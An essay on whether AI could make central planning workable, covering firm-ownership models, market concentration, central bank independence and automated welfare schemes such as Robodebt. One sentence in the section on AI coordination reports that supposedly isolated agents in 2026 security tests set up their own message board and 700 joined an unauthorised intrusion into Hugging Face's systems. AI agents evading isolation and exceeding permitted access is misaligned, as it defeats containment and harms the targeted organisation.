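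Kiesling was answering the economist Daron Acemoglu, who had asked whether Hayek would have accepted central planning if planners' computers had improved enough. She accuses him of treating Hayek's argument as one about computing power. But in a 2023 essay for Project Syndicate, Acemoglu says that Hayek was concerned with creating information as well as processing it, and doubts that even an all-powerful language model could deal with dispersed knowledge. The two disagree more about policy, since Acemoglu thinks that keeping knowledge and power dispersed may now require more regulation.

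### Giving people reasons to reveal and create it

Soviet factory managers could have told planners how much their factories were able to produce, but they often hid it, because planners who learned that a factory had beaten its target would raise the target the next year. Human Progress, a website that promotes free markets, makes the same argument about the public. If people expect the state to seize their goods or control how they use them, they hoard, barter or stop investing, and the planners' data become unreliable.

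Economists have looked for rules that give people a reason to be honest. The field of mechanism design, which Hayek's former student Leonid Hurwicz helped to found, studies how to do this when each person knows something others don't. Fernández Salguero's program tested one simple rule on 1,500 simulated requests for goods. The rule penalised requests that differed from an auditor's estimate. Those who exaggerated asked for between 15% and 140% more than they needed, and on average this left them worse off. But the rule relied on the auditor's estimate being close to the truth, and the test covered only one kind of lie, which everyone told at once.

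AI could help a central planner audit factories. Cameras and sensors might show that a factory was using only half its machines, and software might detect that its electricity bill didn't match its reports. This would have made it harder for Soviet managers to hide spare capacity or file false reports. Monitoring would do less to encourage people to look for a better way of building a bus, because it wouldn't reveal that a worker had an idea and kept quiet. A planner could offer prizes for ideas but would have to decide which ones deserved them, whereas a company with a better bus can show its worth by selling it.

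### Cafés and headquarters

Control can become more centralised without a government planning everything. Companies already plan internally, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig model when companies would gain from doing more of it. Their model has a headquarters and two managers, who might each run a café. Before any sales, each party can put in effort that no contract could specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Afterwards they divide the surplus using the Shapley value, which gives each party the average of what it would add by joining the business, taken over all the orders in which the three could have joined.

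Suppose a little more effort by one manager adds $6 to what she and headquarters could earn together from her café. If she owns the café, she could earn a fraction α of that $6 without headquarters, where α measures her local autonomy. With α = 0.2, she could earn $1.20. If headquarters owns both cafés, it can coordinate them, perhaps by sharing staff and deliveries, and her extra effort becomes worth λ times as much, or $6λ. But she can then earn nothing without headquarters.

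There are six possible orders. In three of them the manager joins before headquarters, so she contributes only what she could earn alone. In one she joins after headquarters but before the other manager. In the remaining two she joins last, and her reward is the same whoever owns the cafés. Leaving those two aside, her extra effort earns her

½ × $1.20 + ⅙ × $6 = $1.60

if she owns her café, and

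⅙ × $6λ = $λ

if headquarters does. She therefore has more reason to work hard under central ownership if λ is greater than 1.6. The general condition is

λ > 1 + 3α

Headquarters always has at least as much reason to invest when it owns both cafés. So when the condition holds, everyone puts in more effort and the total surplus is higher.

Hayek's argument is a special case of the model. Suppose only the manager can hold the knowledge her café needs, and the café is worthless without it. Owning a second café then gives headquarters nothing to coordinate when that café's manager is absent, so λ is in effect 1. Central ownership removes the managers' independent income without any benefit, so it is better for the managers to own the cafés. If AI can transfer their knowledge to headquarters, the gain from coordination returns.

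Headquarters must also be able to handle all this information. Suppose there are N managers, and headquarters can coordinate only K of their cafés. Central ownership then produces more surplus if

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

For ten cafés and α = 0.2, λ must exceed about 6.2 if headquarters can coordinate only two of them (K = 2), 2.5 if it can coordinate five, and 1.24 if it can coordinate all ten. When K is small, most managers have given up ownership without gaining coordination, so the gains in the few coordinated cafés have to be large. AI that raised K from two to ten could make centralisation worthwhile even if coordination added only a quarter to the value of each manager's effort.

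These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since central ownership can produce more surplus even when λ is below the threshold, for example if headquarters' effort matters much more than the managers' effort. The model also assumes that coordination raises the value of effort by the same factor whichever cafés are involved, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig do not estimate λ or α for any real company. Most importantly, the conditions concern surplus, not accountability, so a chain could easily meet them even if its managers and customers had no way to question anything headquarters did.

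The model also does not show that a state could plan a whole economy. Managers at headquarters know what flour, rent and ovens cost because the company buys them from other companies. Davidson borrows the economist Murray Rothbard's argument that planning inside a firm works only while outside markets supply such prices. A company that bought up its suppliers, and then their suppliers, would eventually face the problem Mises described with the aluminium.

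### Knowledge can also move outwards

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, the economist Avi Goldfarb accepts that AI may centralise companies but argues that it could also decentralise them. He points out that in a franchise, much of the tacit knowledge about marketing and supply chains is at headquarters, while the local manager follows a manual. If AI gave a café owner the same skill at forecasting demand and managing stock, she might no longer need the franchise. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge can move in this direction, but still expect centralisation where coordination matters a lot.

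Goldfarb's argument depends on good AI being widely available, which he thinks competition between models would encourage. He cites sellers who use Amazon and Shopify for payments and logistics while making their own business decisions. Amazon, however, sets sellers' fees and decides which products shoppers see first. If thousands of independent cafés all relied on one company's AI, they might similarly have little control over their businesses, even if they owned their equipment. Goldfarb also warns that making powerful AI widely available would give more people the means to carry out cyberattacks and spread misinformation.

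Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, suggest that the result depends on which abilities improve. In their model, AI that is better at particular tasks can make firms smaller, because one person with AI can do more. AI that is better at coordination makes them larger. In their worked example, the most productive size for a firm is

1.75/(1 − c) − 1

workers, human or AI, where c measures how well they coordinate. At c = 0.75 the best size is 6, and at c = 0.97 it is about 57. Once c exceeds 1, productivity keeps rising with size, and a single giant AI firm takes over any market that is large enough. Imas and colleagues present this as a scenario and not a forecast.

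AI systems don't yet coordinate that well. Imas and colleagues cite 2025 research in which adding agents lowered performance by 39% to 70% on tasks that required planning a sequence of steps. OpenAI researchers who have run thousands of agents on open mathematical problems also say it is still hard to get them to divide up the work. And agents that coordinate well may not do what headquarters wants. During security tests in July 2026, supposedly isolated agents set up their own message board, and 700 of them joined an unauthorised intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face's systems.

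AI could also make it cheaper for separate firms to deal with one another. Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that companies exist because finding suppliers and negotiating contracts is costly, so it is often cheaper to direct an employee. *The Headless Firm* (2026) argues that AI lowers the costs of both managing people inside a firm and buying from outside, and predicts that AI will divide industries between very large and very small firms.

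### What has happened to firms so far

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's clearest evidence comes from American retailing. In the 1980s, the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. Its co-founder, Debbi Fields, said a manager's job was to carry out the plan, not to make one. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central staff decided what each store would sell. The four largest firms' share of US retail sales has risen from less than 15% in the 1970s to more than 40%.

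These cases show that better information technology can move decisions to the centre. They are weaker evidence about AI, since most of the change came before modern AI and had other causes too, such as cheaper imports and mergers. National concentration figures can also mislead. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite research which found that retailers expanding into new areas caused most of the rise in national concentration since 1990. If a town gains a Walmart and keeps its old supermarket, its shoppers have more choice, even as the national market becomes more concentrated.

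Outside retailing, the trend is less clear. The Federal Reserve (2023) used census data to calculate how the share of the four largest firms in each industry changed between 1997 and 2017, giving more weight to industries with larger sales. The average rose by 18.9 percentage points in retail and 9.0 in finance and insurance, but by only 1.5 in manufacturing, and it fell by 5.4 in health care. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, reports that the average for all industries was 35.0% in 2002 and 34.7% in 2022. This average apparently gave every industry equal weight. Among industries that the census recorded in both years, the share rose by 2.6 points on average.

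These census figures end in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they cannot show the effects of generative AI. Between 17% and 20% of American businesses used AI between December 2025 and May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses a related survey from the winter of 2025–26, puts the figure at 50% to 60% for very large firms in information, professional services and finance. Among firms that used AI, 57% used it in three or fewer parts of the business, such as sales. Large firms are ahead, but few firms of any size seem to have reorganised around AI.

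New firms may be going the other way. The Next Web's *AI-native startups hire fewer juniors and more elites, Harvard study finds* describes a working paper that found start-ups built around AI were 25% smaller than other start-ups. However, *Competition in the age of AI* (2026), an OECD working paper, found that large companies frequently buy AI start-ups. It found no significant link between the use of older, non-generative AI and market power. It also found signs that generative AI offers opportunities to smaller firms and advantages to already strong firms.

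*Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?* (Firooz, Leduc and Liu, 2026) offers a model that could reconcile these findings. In the model, using AI has fixed costs that large firms can afford first, so concentration rises. Once AI has spread far enough, smaller firms adopt it and take back some of the market. If the model is right, we can't infer much about eventual concentration from the present lead of large firms. However, the model covers firms that use AI, and the companies that supply it could remain few.

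### When economic power becomes political

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that the political danger of centralising decisions depends less on centralisation itself than on whether anyone can hold the people in charge to account. A supermarket chain that decides at headquarters which ice cream each shop sells, for example, has little power over the public while shoppers can go elsewhere. Brynjolfsson has since sounded more worried. Hot Air's *Could AI Undermine Hayek's Point About the Limits of Central Planning* (2026) quotes him as saying that the current path carries a very real risk of extreme economic and political concentration.

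Lobbying is one way this could happen. A few large companies with a lot to gain from a rule can organise more easily than millions of customers who would each lose a little. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite a study by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, which found that US policy follows the wishes of economic elites and organised interests more closely than those of average citizens. Critics of the study reply that rich and middle-income Americans usually want the same policies, so ordinary people often get what they want anyway.

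A company whose AI advises voters could also sway them in its own favour, as in the 80,000 Hours merger scenario. Acemoglu worries that much of humanity could end up getting its information from the same model. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig add that AI could, more slowly, reduce political participation. People may get less education if AI reduces its rewards, and educated people tend to take more part in politics. They call the size of this effect an open question.

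Still, governments have sometimes defeated very large companies. AT&T once ran most of the American telephone system, and in 1984 the US government broke it up. Customers could still make calls the next day because regional companies took over the local lines. Suppose instead that one company's AI scheduled a country's food deliveries, hospital supplies and electricity, and that nobody else could do it. The company's economic position would then give it political power, even if it never lobbied anyone, because the government could not suspend it without intolerable harm to the public.

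Laws can keep a country from reaching that point. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention merger control and rules that let customers take their data to a competitor. But in the model, if λ is high, splitting up a centralised company will reduce the surplus, and voters would have to decide how much of it they were willing to give up to keep alternatives.

### Could planning be democratic?

Public ownership would take this power away from private companies, but a planner with perfect information might still use it badly. Acemoglu points to the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s. He argues that Stalin had enough information and used it to take as much grain from the region as he could, so the famine did not result from a failure to calculate the right allocation.

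Supporters of democratic planning would answer that Stalin never faced a free election. Hayek doubted that elections would keep voters in control of a planned economy. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), he argued that a plan for the whole economy needs a single ranking of goals, which voters do not share. A parliament may agree to have a plan but disagree about what should be in it. It can't decide on steel, housing and school meals in separate votes, because each affects the others, so it leaves the plan to experts, who then decide whose needs come first.

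AI weakens part of this argument. A planning office that took months to produce one consistent plan could only ask parliament to accept or reject it. With enough computing power, the office could produce fifty plans, including some that the opposition had requested, and forecast how each would affect rents, wages and hospital waiting times. Legislators could change a plan and see the new forecast the same day. They would still disagree about which plan was best, and they would need an independent way to check the office's forecasts, but the experts would have less excuse for making the choice themselves.

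Democracies have planned their economies on a large scale when most people shared a goal. During the Second World War, the British and American governments rationed food, fixed prices and told factories what to make. They later gave up most of these controls, although Britain didn't end food rationing until 1954. Both countries had private firms and recent market prices to return to, and few peacetime goals are as widely shared as winning a war.

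A more serious problem is that people could lose the means to oppose the government. Leon Trotsky, in exile from the Soviet Union, wrote in 1937 that where the state is the only employer, people who oppose it slowly starve. In a mixed economy, someone who angers the government can usually still find a private employer and a private landlord. A plan that covered the whole economy would remove both options, and if AI did most of the work, the planners would not need their critics' labour.

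None of this rules out planning particular services. A city council that decides where buses will run is planning, but it buys fuel at market prices, and its residents can compare their buses with those of other cities and vote the council out. Fernández Salguero draws on the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's work on polycentric governance, in which several partly independent bodies share authority and local ones keep control over what they know best. He suggests that future models should include regional planners, industry councils, firms and households instead of a single planner. Such a system would give up some gains from coordination but give people more than one place to object.

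Planning a single service would also be easier to undo than planning the whole economy. A council that regrets its bus plan can invite companies to bid, because the companies exist and know what buses and drivers cost. After communism, Russia had to rebuild its markets with few such companies, and its official output fell by about 40% between 1990 and 1998. Voters in a fully planned economy might be afraid to end the plan even if they kept the legal right to do so.

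## What independent central banks and agencies show about expert rule

Most democracies already let a committee of unelected experts set one important price, the short-term interest rate. They have done so long enough to show whether experts decide better than politicians, who loses when they do, and how easily the public can take the decision back.

### Does independence lower inflation?

The time-inconsistency model predicts that a government will get lower inflation, without a lasting loss of output, if it lets a central bank it cannot easily overrule set interest rates. In "Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance" (1993), Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers tested this on 16 rich countries between 1955 and 1988. Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, averaged inflation of about 3% a year. Spain and New Zealand, which had the least independent,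 averaged 8.5% and 7.6%. Growth and unemployment showed no such pattern, so lower inflation did not seem to reduce output or employment.

Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti (1992) studied 72 countries from 1950 to 1989 and found that a central bank's legal independence predicted inflation only in the rich ones. In developing countries, inflation was more closely related to how often the government replaced its central bank governor, which happened almost once a year in Argentina.

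These comparisons can't establish that independence caused low inflation. Germans remembered the hyperinflation of 1923 and might have insisted on stable prices under any law. The economist Adam Posen argued that where banks and other financial firms are politically strong, they lobby for both an independent central bank and low inflation. In New Zealand, inflation fell from almost 16% in 1987 to about 6% in 1989, before the country's central bank independence law took effect in 1990.

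Better evidence comes from a surprise announcement in May 1997, when Britain's Labour government, days after winning an election, said that the Bank of England would set interest rates. Mark Spiegel (1998) compared the prices of ordinary and inflation-protected government bonds and estimated that expected long-run inflation fell by about half a percentage point. Investors evidently believed that independence would lower inflation, although this doesn't prove they were right.

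Later studies followed many countries over time, and their results conflict. Jeroen Klomp and Jakob de Haan (2010) reviewed 59 studies and found that journals had favoured positive results, but that central bank independence still had a real effect on inflation after they corrected for this. But their own analysis of more than 100 countries found no general relationship. Ana Carolina Garriga and Cesar Rodriguez (2020) did find one in 118 developing countries between 1980 and 2013, and it was stronger in democracies. This may be because, as Cristina Bodea and Raymond Hicks (2015) argue, a dictator can quietly ignore a central bank law, whereas in a democracy the opposition and the press can expose a government that pressures the bank.

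Independence therefore probably lowers inflation somewhat, though nobody has established by how much, and it seems to work best where ordinary politics protects it. It does not prevent large mistakes. In 2022 inflation reached 9.1% in the United States, 10.6% in the euro area and 11.1% in Britain, although all three central banks were aiming for 2%. Energy prices and supply shortages explain much of this, but critics had warned that the banks were raising rates too late. The Bank of England asked Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank, to examine its forecasting. His 2024 review found out-of-date software and serious weaknesses in the Bank's main economic model.

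### Who gains and who loses

Between December 2021 and August 2023, the Bank of England raised its interest rate from 0.1% to 5.25%. This added about £10,000 a year in interest for a household with a £200,000 mortgage whose rate moved in step, while a pensioner with savings gained. The public did not vote on either change, though the Bank was pursuing a target set by the elected government.

Michaël Aklin, Andreas Kern and Mario Negre argue in "Does Central Bank Independence Increase Inequality?" (2021) that independence also has slower effects through government policy. A government that cannot count on cheap money has less room to spend on redistribution and more reason to deregulate finance, which raises the value of assets that mostly belong to the rich. It may also weaken trade unions so that rising wages do not lead the central bank to raise interest rates. They find that inequality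 rose with independence across countries.

Their evidence has the same weakness as the evidence on inflation. Many governments that freed their central banks in the 1980s and 1990s were also deregulating finance and confronting unions because they believed in markets, and they might have done both even if they had not freed their central banks. High inflation can hurt the poor too. Christina and David Romer (1999) found that the poor did better over the long run in countries with low and stable inflation, although loose monetary policy reduced poverty for a while.

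Whether monetary policy appears to widen inequality depends on how its gains are measured. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Bank of England cut rates and bought bonds, which raised asset prices. Its own researchers estimated in 2018 that these policies had added about £350,000 to the wealth of the average household in the richest tenth and about £3,000 in the poorest tenth. The gains were similar as a proportion of existing wealth, so standard measures of inequality hardly moved, though that may not reassure someone who rents and has no savings.

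### Tucker's conditions for delegation

Paul Tucker worked at the Bank of England for more than thirty years and became its deputy governor. In *Unelected Power* (2018), he asks when a democracy may give such an institution power that elected politicians cannot override from day to day. He does not think that expertise is enough. If ministers only lack knowledge, experts can advise them in public and leave the decision to them. Delegation needs a further reason, which is usually that politicians could not keep their own promise to pursue a goal the public has settled on. Tucker's main conditions are that:

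- the legislature can state the goal clearly enough to tell whether the agency is meeting it;
- the agency's methods are likely to work, and experts outside it can judge how well it uses them;
- the law limits the agency's powers and sets out how it must decide, preferably by a vote of several people with long, staggered terms;
- the agency publishes the principles it follows and explains its decisions;
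- the agency does not make major choices about who gains and loses, or about society's values;
- everyone knows in advance who will decide if an emergency takes the agency to the limit of its powers.

Britain's arrangement comes close to meeting these conditions. The government sets the inflation target, currently 2%. A committee of nine meets eight times a year and publishes how each member voted. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the governor must write an open letter explaining why. The Treasury can give the Bank orders in "extreme economic circumstances", but these lapse after 28 days unless Parliament approves them. Parliament could also end the Bank's independence with an ordinary act.

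The European Central Bank is much harder to redirect. European treaties require it to keep prices stable, but the bank itself decided that this means 2% inflation. Changing its mandate would normally take the agreement of every European Union member state, so no single country's voters can do it.

The condition about gains and losses is the hardest to apply, since every change in interest rates helps some people and harms others. Tucker argues that a central bank may cause such effects while pursuing its goal but may not set out to favor one group over another. The legislature can then use taxes and benefits to compensate the losers. This rule is workable if the legislature is free to act, but Aklin and colleagues argue that central bank independence makes governments less willing or able to compensate them.

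### The troika in Greece

In 2010 Greece could no longer borrow at rates it could afford, partly because earlier governments had concealed the size of their deficits. Other euro-area states and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) lent it money on condition that it cut spending, raised taxes and changed its labour and pension laws. Officials from the European Commission, the ECB and the IMF negotiated the conditions and checked whether Greece was meeting them. Greeks called the three institutions the troika.

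| Body | Role | Who could remove its leaders |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Negotiated and monitored the conditions | European Parliament, by a two-thirds vote |
| ECB | Advised on the conditions and could limit emergency loans to Greek banks | Nobody, over a disagreement about policy |
| IMF | Lent money and monitored the conditions | A board on which richer states have more votes |
| Eurogroup (euro-area finance ministers) | Approved the loans and their terms | Each minister's own parliament and voters |
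| Greek government | Signed the agreements and passed the laws | Greek parliament and voters |

Greek voters could remove only the people in the last row of the table, and they did so repeatedly. In November 2011 Prime Minister George Papandreou resigned after proposing a referendum on the loan terms and then dropping it under pressure from other governments. The parties replaced him with Lucas Papademos, a former vice-president of the ECB who had never stood for election, though parliament approved his government. In January 2015 voters elected the left-wing party Syriza, which had promised to end austerity.

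Negotiations broke down that June, and the new government called a referendum on the creditors' terms. The ECB then refused to raise the limit on emergency loans to Greek banks. The government closed the banks and restricted withdrawals to €60 a day. On 5 July, 61% of voters rejected the terms. But the government had no other source of euros and most Greeks wanted to keep the currency, so eight days later it accepted a new programme that was in many ways as strict.

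The creditors also had a democratic case. The money came from taxpayers in other countries, whose parliaments could refuse to lend it, as Slovakia's did in August 2010. Lenders usually set conditions, and Greece remained legally free to reject them. The ECB could also say that its rules allowed emergency loans only to solvent banks. But the solvency of Greek banks depended on whether the creditors would reach a deal with the government. By making a seemingly technical judgement about solvency, the ECB therefore decided how long an elected government could keep refusing the creditors' terms.

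The Greek programme clearly failed Tucker's conditions, because setting wages, pensions and taxes involves major choices about who gains and loses, and no law gave unelected officials a clear and limited goal for them. The officials' forecasts were also wrong. The IMF expected Greek output to fall by about 5.5% between 2009 and 2012, but it fell by 17%. Unemployment reached 25%, not the forecast 15%. The IMF admitted "notable failures" in a 2013 evaluation, when Greece was already on its second programme.

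Courts and auditors could each review only part of the arrangement, and the bodies involved in it could each point to another as the one responsible. Greece's highest administrative court upheld the first programme's cuts in 2012, then ruled in 2015 that some later pension cuts were unconstitutional. In a 2016 case about a similar programme in Cyprus, the European Court of Justice held that the Commission must respect fundamental rights when it takes part in such agreements. But in 2020 it held that people could not sue the Eurogroup for damages before the EU's courts, because the Eurogroup is only an informal meeting of ministers. When the European Court of Auditors examined the Greek programmes in 2017, the ECB disputed its authority to review the bank's role and gave it too little information to do so.

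### Agencies that a president can dismiss

One way to make independent experts answerable to voters is to let an elected leader dismiss them. The United States recently adopted this remedy for most of its independent agencies. In March 2025 President Trump fired the two Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer and competition law, although the law allowed him to remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six of the nine Supreme Court justices sided with the president and overruled a 1935 precedent that had protected such officials.

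The majority argued that commissioners must answer to the president because they use his power to enforce the law, and he answers to the people. On this view, an official whom the president cannot fire is not accountable to voters. The majority also doubted that such agencies had ever been independent, since officials who are free of the president may serve members of Congress instead.

In her dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied that presidents already had plenty of influence. The commission's priorities had changed from one administration to the next, because presidents appointed its members and chose its chair. The protection only prevented a president from emptying the agency of opponents. After the dismissals, the five-seat commission had only two members, both Republicans. Sotomayor added that Congress would find it hard to take the power back, because it would need enough votes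 to override a veto.

Tucker's conditions partly support each side. A ban on "unfair methods of competition" is a much vaguer goal than 2% inflation, and a commission that interprets it makes choices that elected politicians arguably should make. But Congress could have written a clearer goal and kept the commissioners' protection from dismissal. A president who can dismiss them gains control over which companies they investigate, including companies whose owners support his opponents. Voters can punish abuse of that power only at the next presidential election, when they are also judging the economy and foreign policy, and they cannot punish a president in his last term.

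According to Sherman (2026), in *Supreme Court says Fed's Cook can keep her job for now*, the logic of the ruling extends to several other bodies, including the Merit Systems Protection Board. The board hears appeals from federal employees who believe they were fired unlawfully. An official fired for refusing an improper order may now have to appeal to board members whom the president can fire for siding with her.

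Turkey illustrates the danger for monetary policy. President Erdoğan dismissed three central bank governors in less than two years, the last in March 2021, two days after the bank raised interest rates. The next governor cut rates while prices were rising, and inflation passed 85% in October 2022. Erdoğan won re-election the following May, then appointed officials who raised rates sharply. Presidential control made one person clearly responsible for inflation, but voters had to weigh inflation against everything else he had done.

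Politicians can influence a central bank without dismissing its officials. Thomas Drechsel's "Estimating the Effects of Political Pressure on the Fed" uses records of contacts between American presidents and officials of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, from 1933 to 2016. Drechsel used Richard Nixon's push for lower interest rates before the 1972 election to identify political pressure in the data. He found that such pressure raised prices persistently and did not increase output.

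### The attempt to remove Lisa Cook

The Federal Reserve has so far kept its protection. Its seven governors serve staggered 14-year terms, so one term ends every two years. If nobody left early, a president would fill only two seats in a four-year term and would need most of a second term to appoint a majority. Replacing the chair doesn't give a president control of the board. Fortune (2026) reports that Jerome Powell stayed on as a governor after Kevin Warsh succeeded him as chair in 2026, although Trump had threatened to fire him if he did.

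In August 2025 Trump tried to fire Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, over an allegation that she had committed mortgage fraud before joining the board. No president had tried to fire a governor before. Cook denies the allegation, and no court had ruled on it by August 2026. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), decided the same day as the Slaughter ruling, five Supreme Court justices let her stay while her lawsuit continues. They held that before firing her, the president must explain the evidence and give her a chance to answer it.

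The majority did not fully define the "cause" that the law requires. It rejected the government's view that almost any concern about a governor's conduct was enough, and Cook's view that private conduct before taking office could never count. It said courts should ask how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the job. Otherwise, it reasoned, a president could use any past mistake as a pretext for removal, and governors would know this when they voted on interest rates.

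The majority distinguished the Federal Reserve from the trade commission on historical grounds, mainly the independence of the national banks that Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816. That history does little to explain why experts should be free to set interest rates but not to regulate nuclear power. Brookings, a research institute in Washington, notes that the ruling also does not settle how much of the Federal Reserve's other work the exception covers.

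In August 2026, Trump again moved to fire Fed governor Lisa Cook, this time with notice. Rugaber (2026), in *Fed governor Lisa Cook slams Trump's renewed threat to fire her*, reports that Cook called any errors in her mortgage documents unintentional and that her lawyers accused the president of trying to bend the bank to his will. If she goes, his appointees could gain a majority on the board. On 9 October he set up a committee to investigate her and ordered her to attend a White House hearing on 5 November, according to PBS News' *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook* (2026). Because Trump is both accusing Cook and appointing her investigators, the hearing may satisfy the ruling's wording while giving her little protection. Much will depend on how closely the courts examine his reasons for firing her.

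### Would an AI system have the same safeguards?

An AI system could easily meet Tucker's first condition. If a legislature told it to keep inflation at 2%, a separate statistics office could check the result every month, as it does now. The other safeguards are harder to reproduce, because they depend on facts about people.

Cook could resist dismissal because she had a named office, a fixed term and a right to a hearing. If an AI system set interest rates, a president who wanted lower ones could have an official or the supplier change its instructions in an afternoon, and the public might never find out. A law could create something like a term of office by allowing changes only on fixed dates and requiring public notice of each change, with a chance for others to object. Errors would then also take longer to fix. The law would still have to name a person accountable for the system's decisions.

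An AI system can easily give reasons for its decisions, but giving useful ones is harder. When members of the Bank of England's committee disagree, outsiders can learn from the published votes that the decision was close and what the arguments against it were. Copies of one AI model would rarely disagree in this way, and even models from different companies might not if the companies had trained them on much the same material.

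Competent outsiders are the safeguard that people would most easily lose. Banks, universities and trade unions employ economists who forecast inflation from public data, and Bernanke could criticise the Bank of England's model because he had access to it and understood it. If an AI supplier kept its model secret, or if outside economists came to rely on that model too, a parliament might keep all its legal powers over the system but have nobody to tell it when to use them. A government that depended on a single AI supplier would be in much the same position as Greece, which had a single source of euros.

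A central bank could let AI prepare forecasts and still keep most of these safeguards if named people voted on the interest rate and could reach and defend a different answer from the system's. Interest rate decisions are also unusually easy to monitor, because the committee publicly announces a single number a few times a year. A benefits agency makes thousands of decisions a week, and often the claimant is the only outsider who sees a given decision.

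## What happened when governments automated decisions

From 2016, Australia's welfare agency sent hundreds of thousands of people letters about income they had supposedly failed to report. The recipients were often the only ones who could see that the sums were wrong, and it took them about three years to make the government admit it. Judges, auditors and public inquiries have since examined this scheme and two others, in the Netherlands and Michigan, closely enough to distinguish what the software did from what ministers, officials and courts did.

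### Robodebt

Australians on unemployment or student benefits had to report their earnings every two weeks, and each payment depended on what they had earned in that fortnight. The tax office usually had only their annual earnings. The scheme that became known as Robodebt divided the annual figure by 26 and compared the result with the fortnightly reports. Officials had long used tax records to pick out cases worth investigating, but under Robodebt they mostly stopped investigating. Instead, people were asked to explain any difference online. If they didn't reply, or couldn't find payslips that were several years old, the system calculated a debt from the average.

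Suppose a woman is unemployed for 13 fortnights and then earns $2,000 in each of the next 13. While unemployed, she correctly reports no income and receives $500 a fortnight. Her $26,000 for the year averages $1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100, someone with that income would be entitled to only $50. The system therefore bills her for 13 × $450, or $5,850, although she owes nothing. The same mistake can affect anyone whose earnings vary, including most people who move in and out of work.

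When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy found that the government had claimed at least A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million of this.

Claimants began publicising their cases at the end of 2016 under the name #NotMyDebt. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled that an average could not prove a debt. The tribunal did not publish such rulings, and the government did not appeal against them or change the scheme. The government conceded in November 2019, after Deanna Amato, whose tax refund it had taken, sued in the Federal Court.

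A royal commission reported in 2023 that Australia's Robodebt scheme was "neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that using averaged income to calculate welfare debts would probably need a change in the law, but the papers that went to the cabinet didn't mention this. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that twelve officials, including two former heads of departments, had broken the code of conduct. It could not punish several of them because they had already left. The national anti-corruption body at first declined to investigate six people whom the royal commission had referred to it, then reversed its decision in 2025. No minister resigned over the scheme. Taxpayers are paying for the compensation, including a further A$475 million that the government agreed to in September 2025.

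Australian employers now report wages every payday, and the welfare agency copies the figures into the claimant's own report for the claimant to check.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents receive childcare benefit in advance, and the tax authority later checks whether they were entitled to it. From 2013 the authority used a machine-learning model to give applications a risk score, and officials reviewed those with the highest scores. The score depended partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the officials saw the score but not the reasons for it.

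Officials made the decisions in these cases, and the worst harm came from what they did after the model had selected someone. They read the law to mean that a parent who could not prove she had paid her own small share of the costs had to repay the whole year's benefit, which could be tens of thousands of euros. The Council of State, the highest administrative court for such cases, accepted this reading until October 2019. Officials also treated whole groups as suspects. In 2014, for example, they stopped payments to about 300 families because they suspected the childminding agency those families used. They labelled many parents as deliberate or grossly negligent, sometimes only because the debt was large, and refused them payment plans.

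The national ombudsman criticised the treatment of those families in 2017. The same year Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, advised that it had acted wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors did not act on her advice, and parliament did not see it until 2020. Journalists and two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept asking questions, and in December 2020 a parliamentary committee concluded that parents had suffered "unprecedented injustice". It blamed parliament and the courts as well as the government.

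The government resigned in January 2021, but Mark Rutte was prime minister again after the next election. Prosecutors decided not to investigate the tax authority. The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its use of applicants' nationality and €3.7 million for a separate fraud blacklist of about 270,000 people. By 2025 the state had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, each entitled to at least €30,000. The inquiries did not establish an error rate for the model, and many victims came under suspicion in other ways, such as the group investigations.

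The Netherlands has had a public register of government algorithms since December 2022, and officials can now reduce disproportionate repayments. But the problem has recurred. In 2024 the government apologised because checks on student grants had indirectly discriminated against students with a migration background. Those checks used a few simple criteria, such as how far students lived from their parents.

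### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan went further than the Dutch by letting software decide that people had committed fraud. From October 2013 the state's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to compare claimants' reports with those of their employers. The system sometimes spread a worker's pay for a quarter evenly over the weeks, the same mistake as in Robodebt. When it found a difference, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer used. If the claimant did not answer within ten days, the system issued a finding of fraud. The claimant then had to repay the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times that amount, and the state could take both from wages and tax refunds.

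The agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings from the system's first 22 months. It reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings the system had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 in which an official had played some part.

Software can produce results like these even if it is right about most people. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 claimants are cheating, and that a system catches 900 of them but wrongly accuses 5% of the honest claimants, which is 4,950 people. The system has classified about 95% of claimants correctly, yet about 85% of the people it accuses are innocent. When fraud is rare, an agency should therefore never treat a flag as a finding of fraud.

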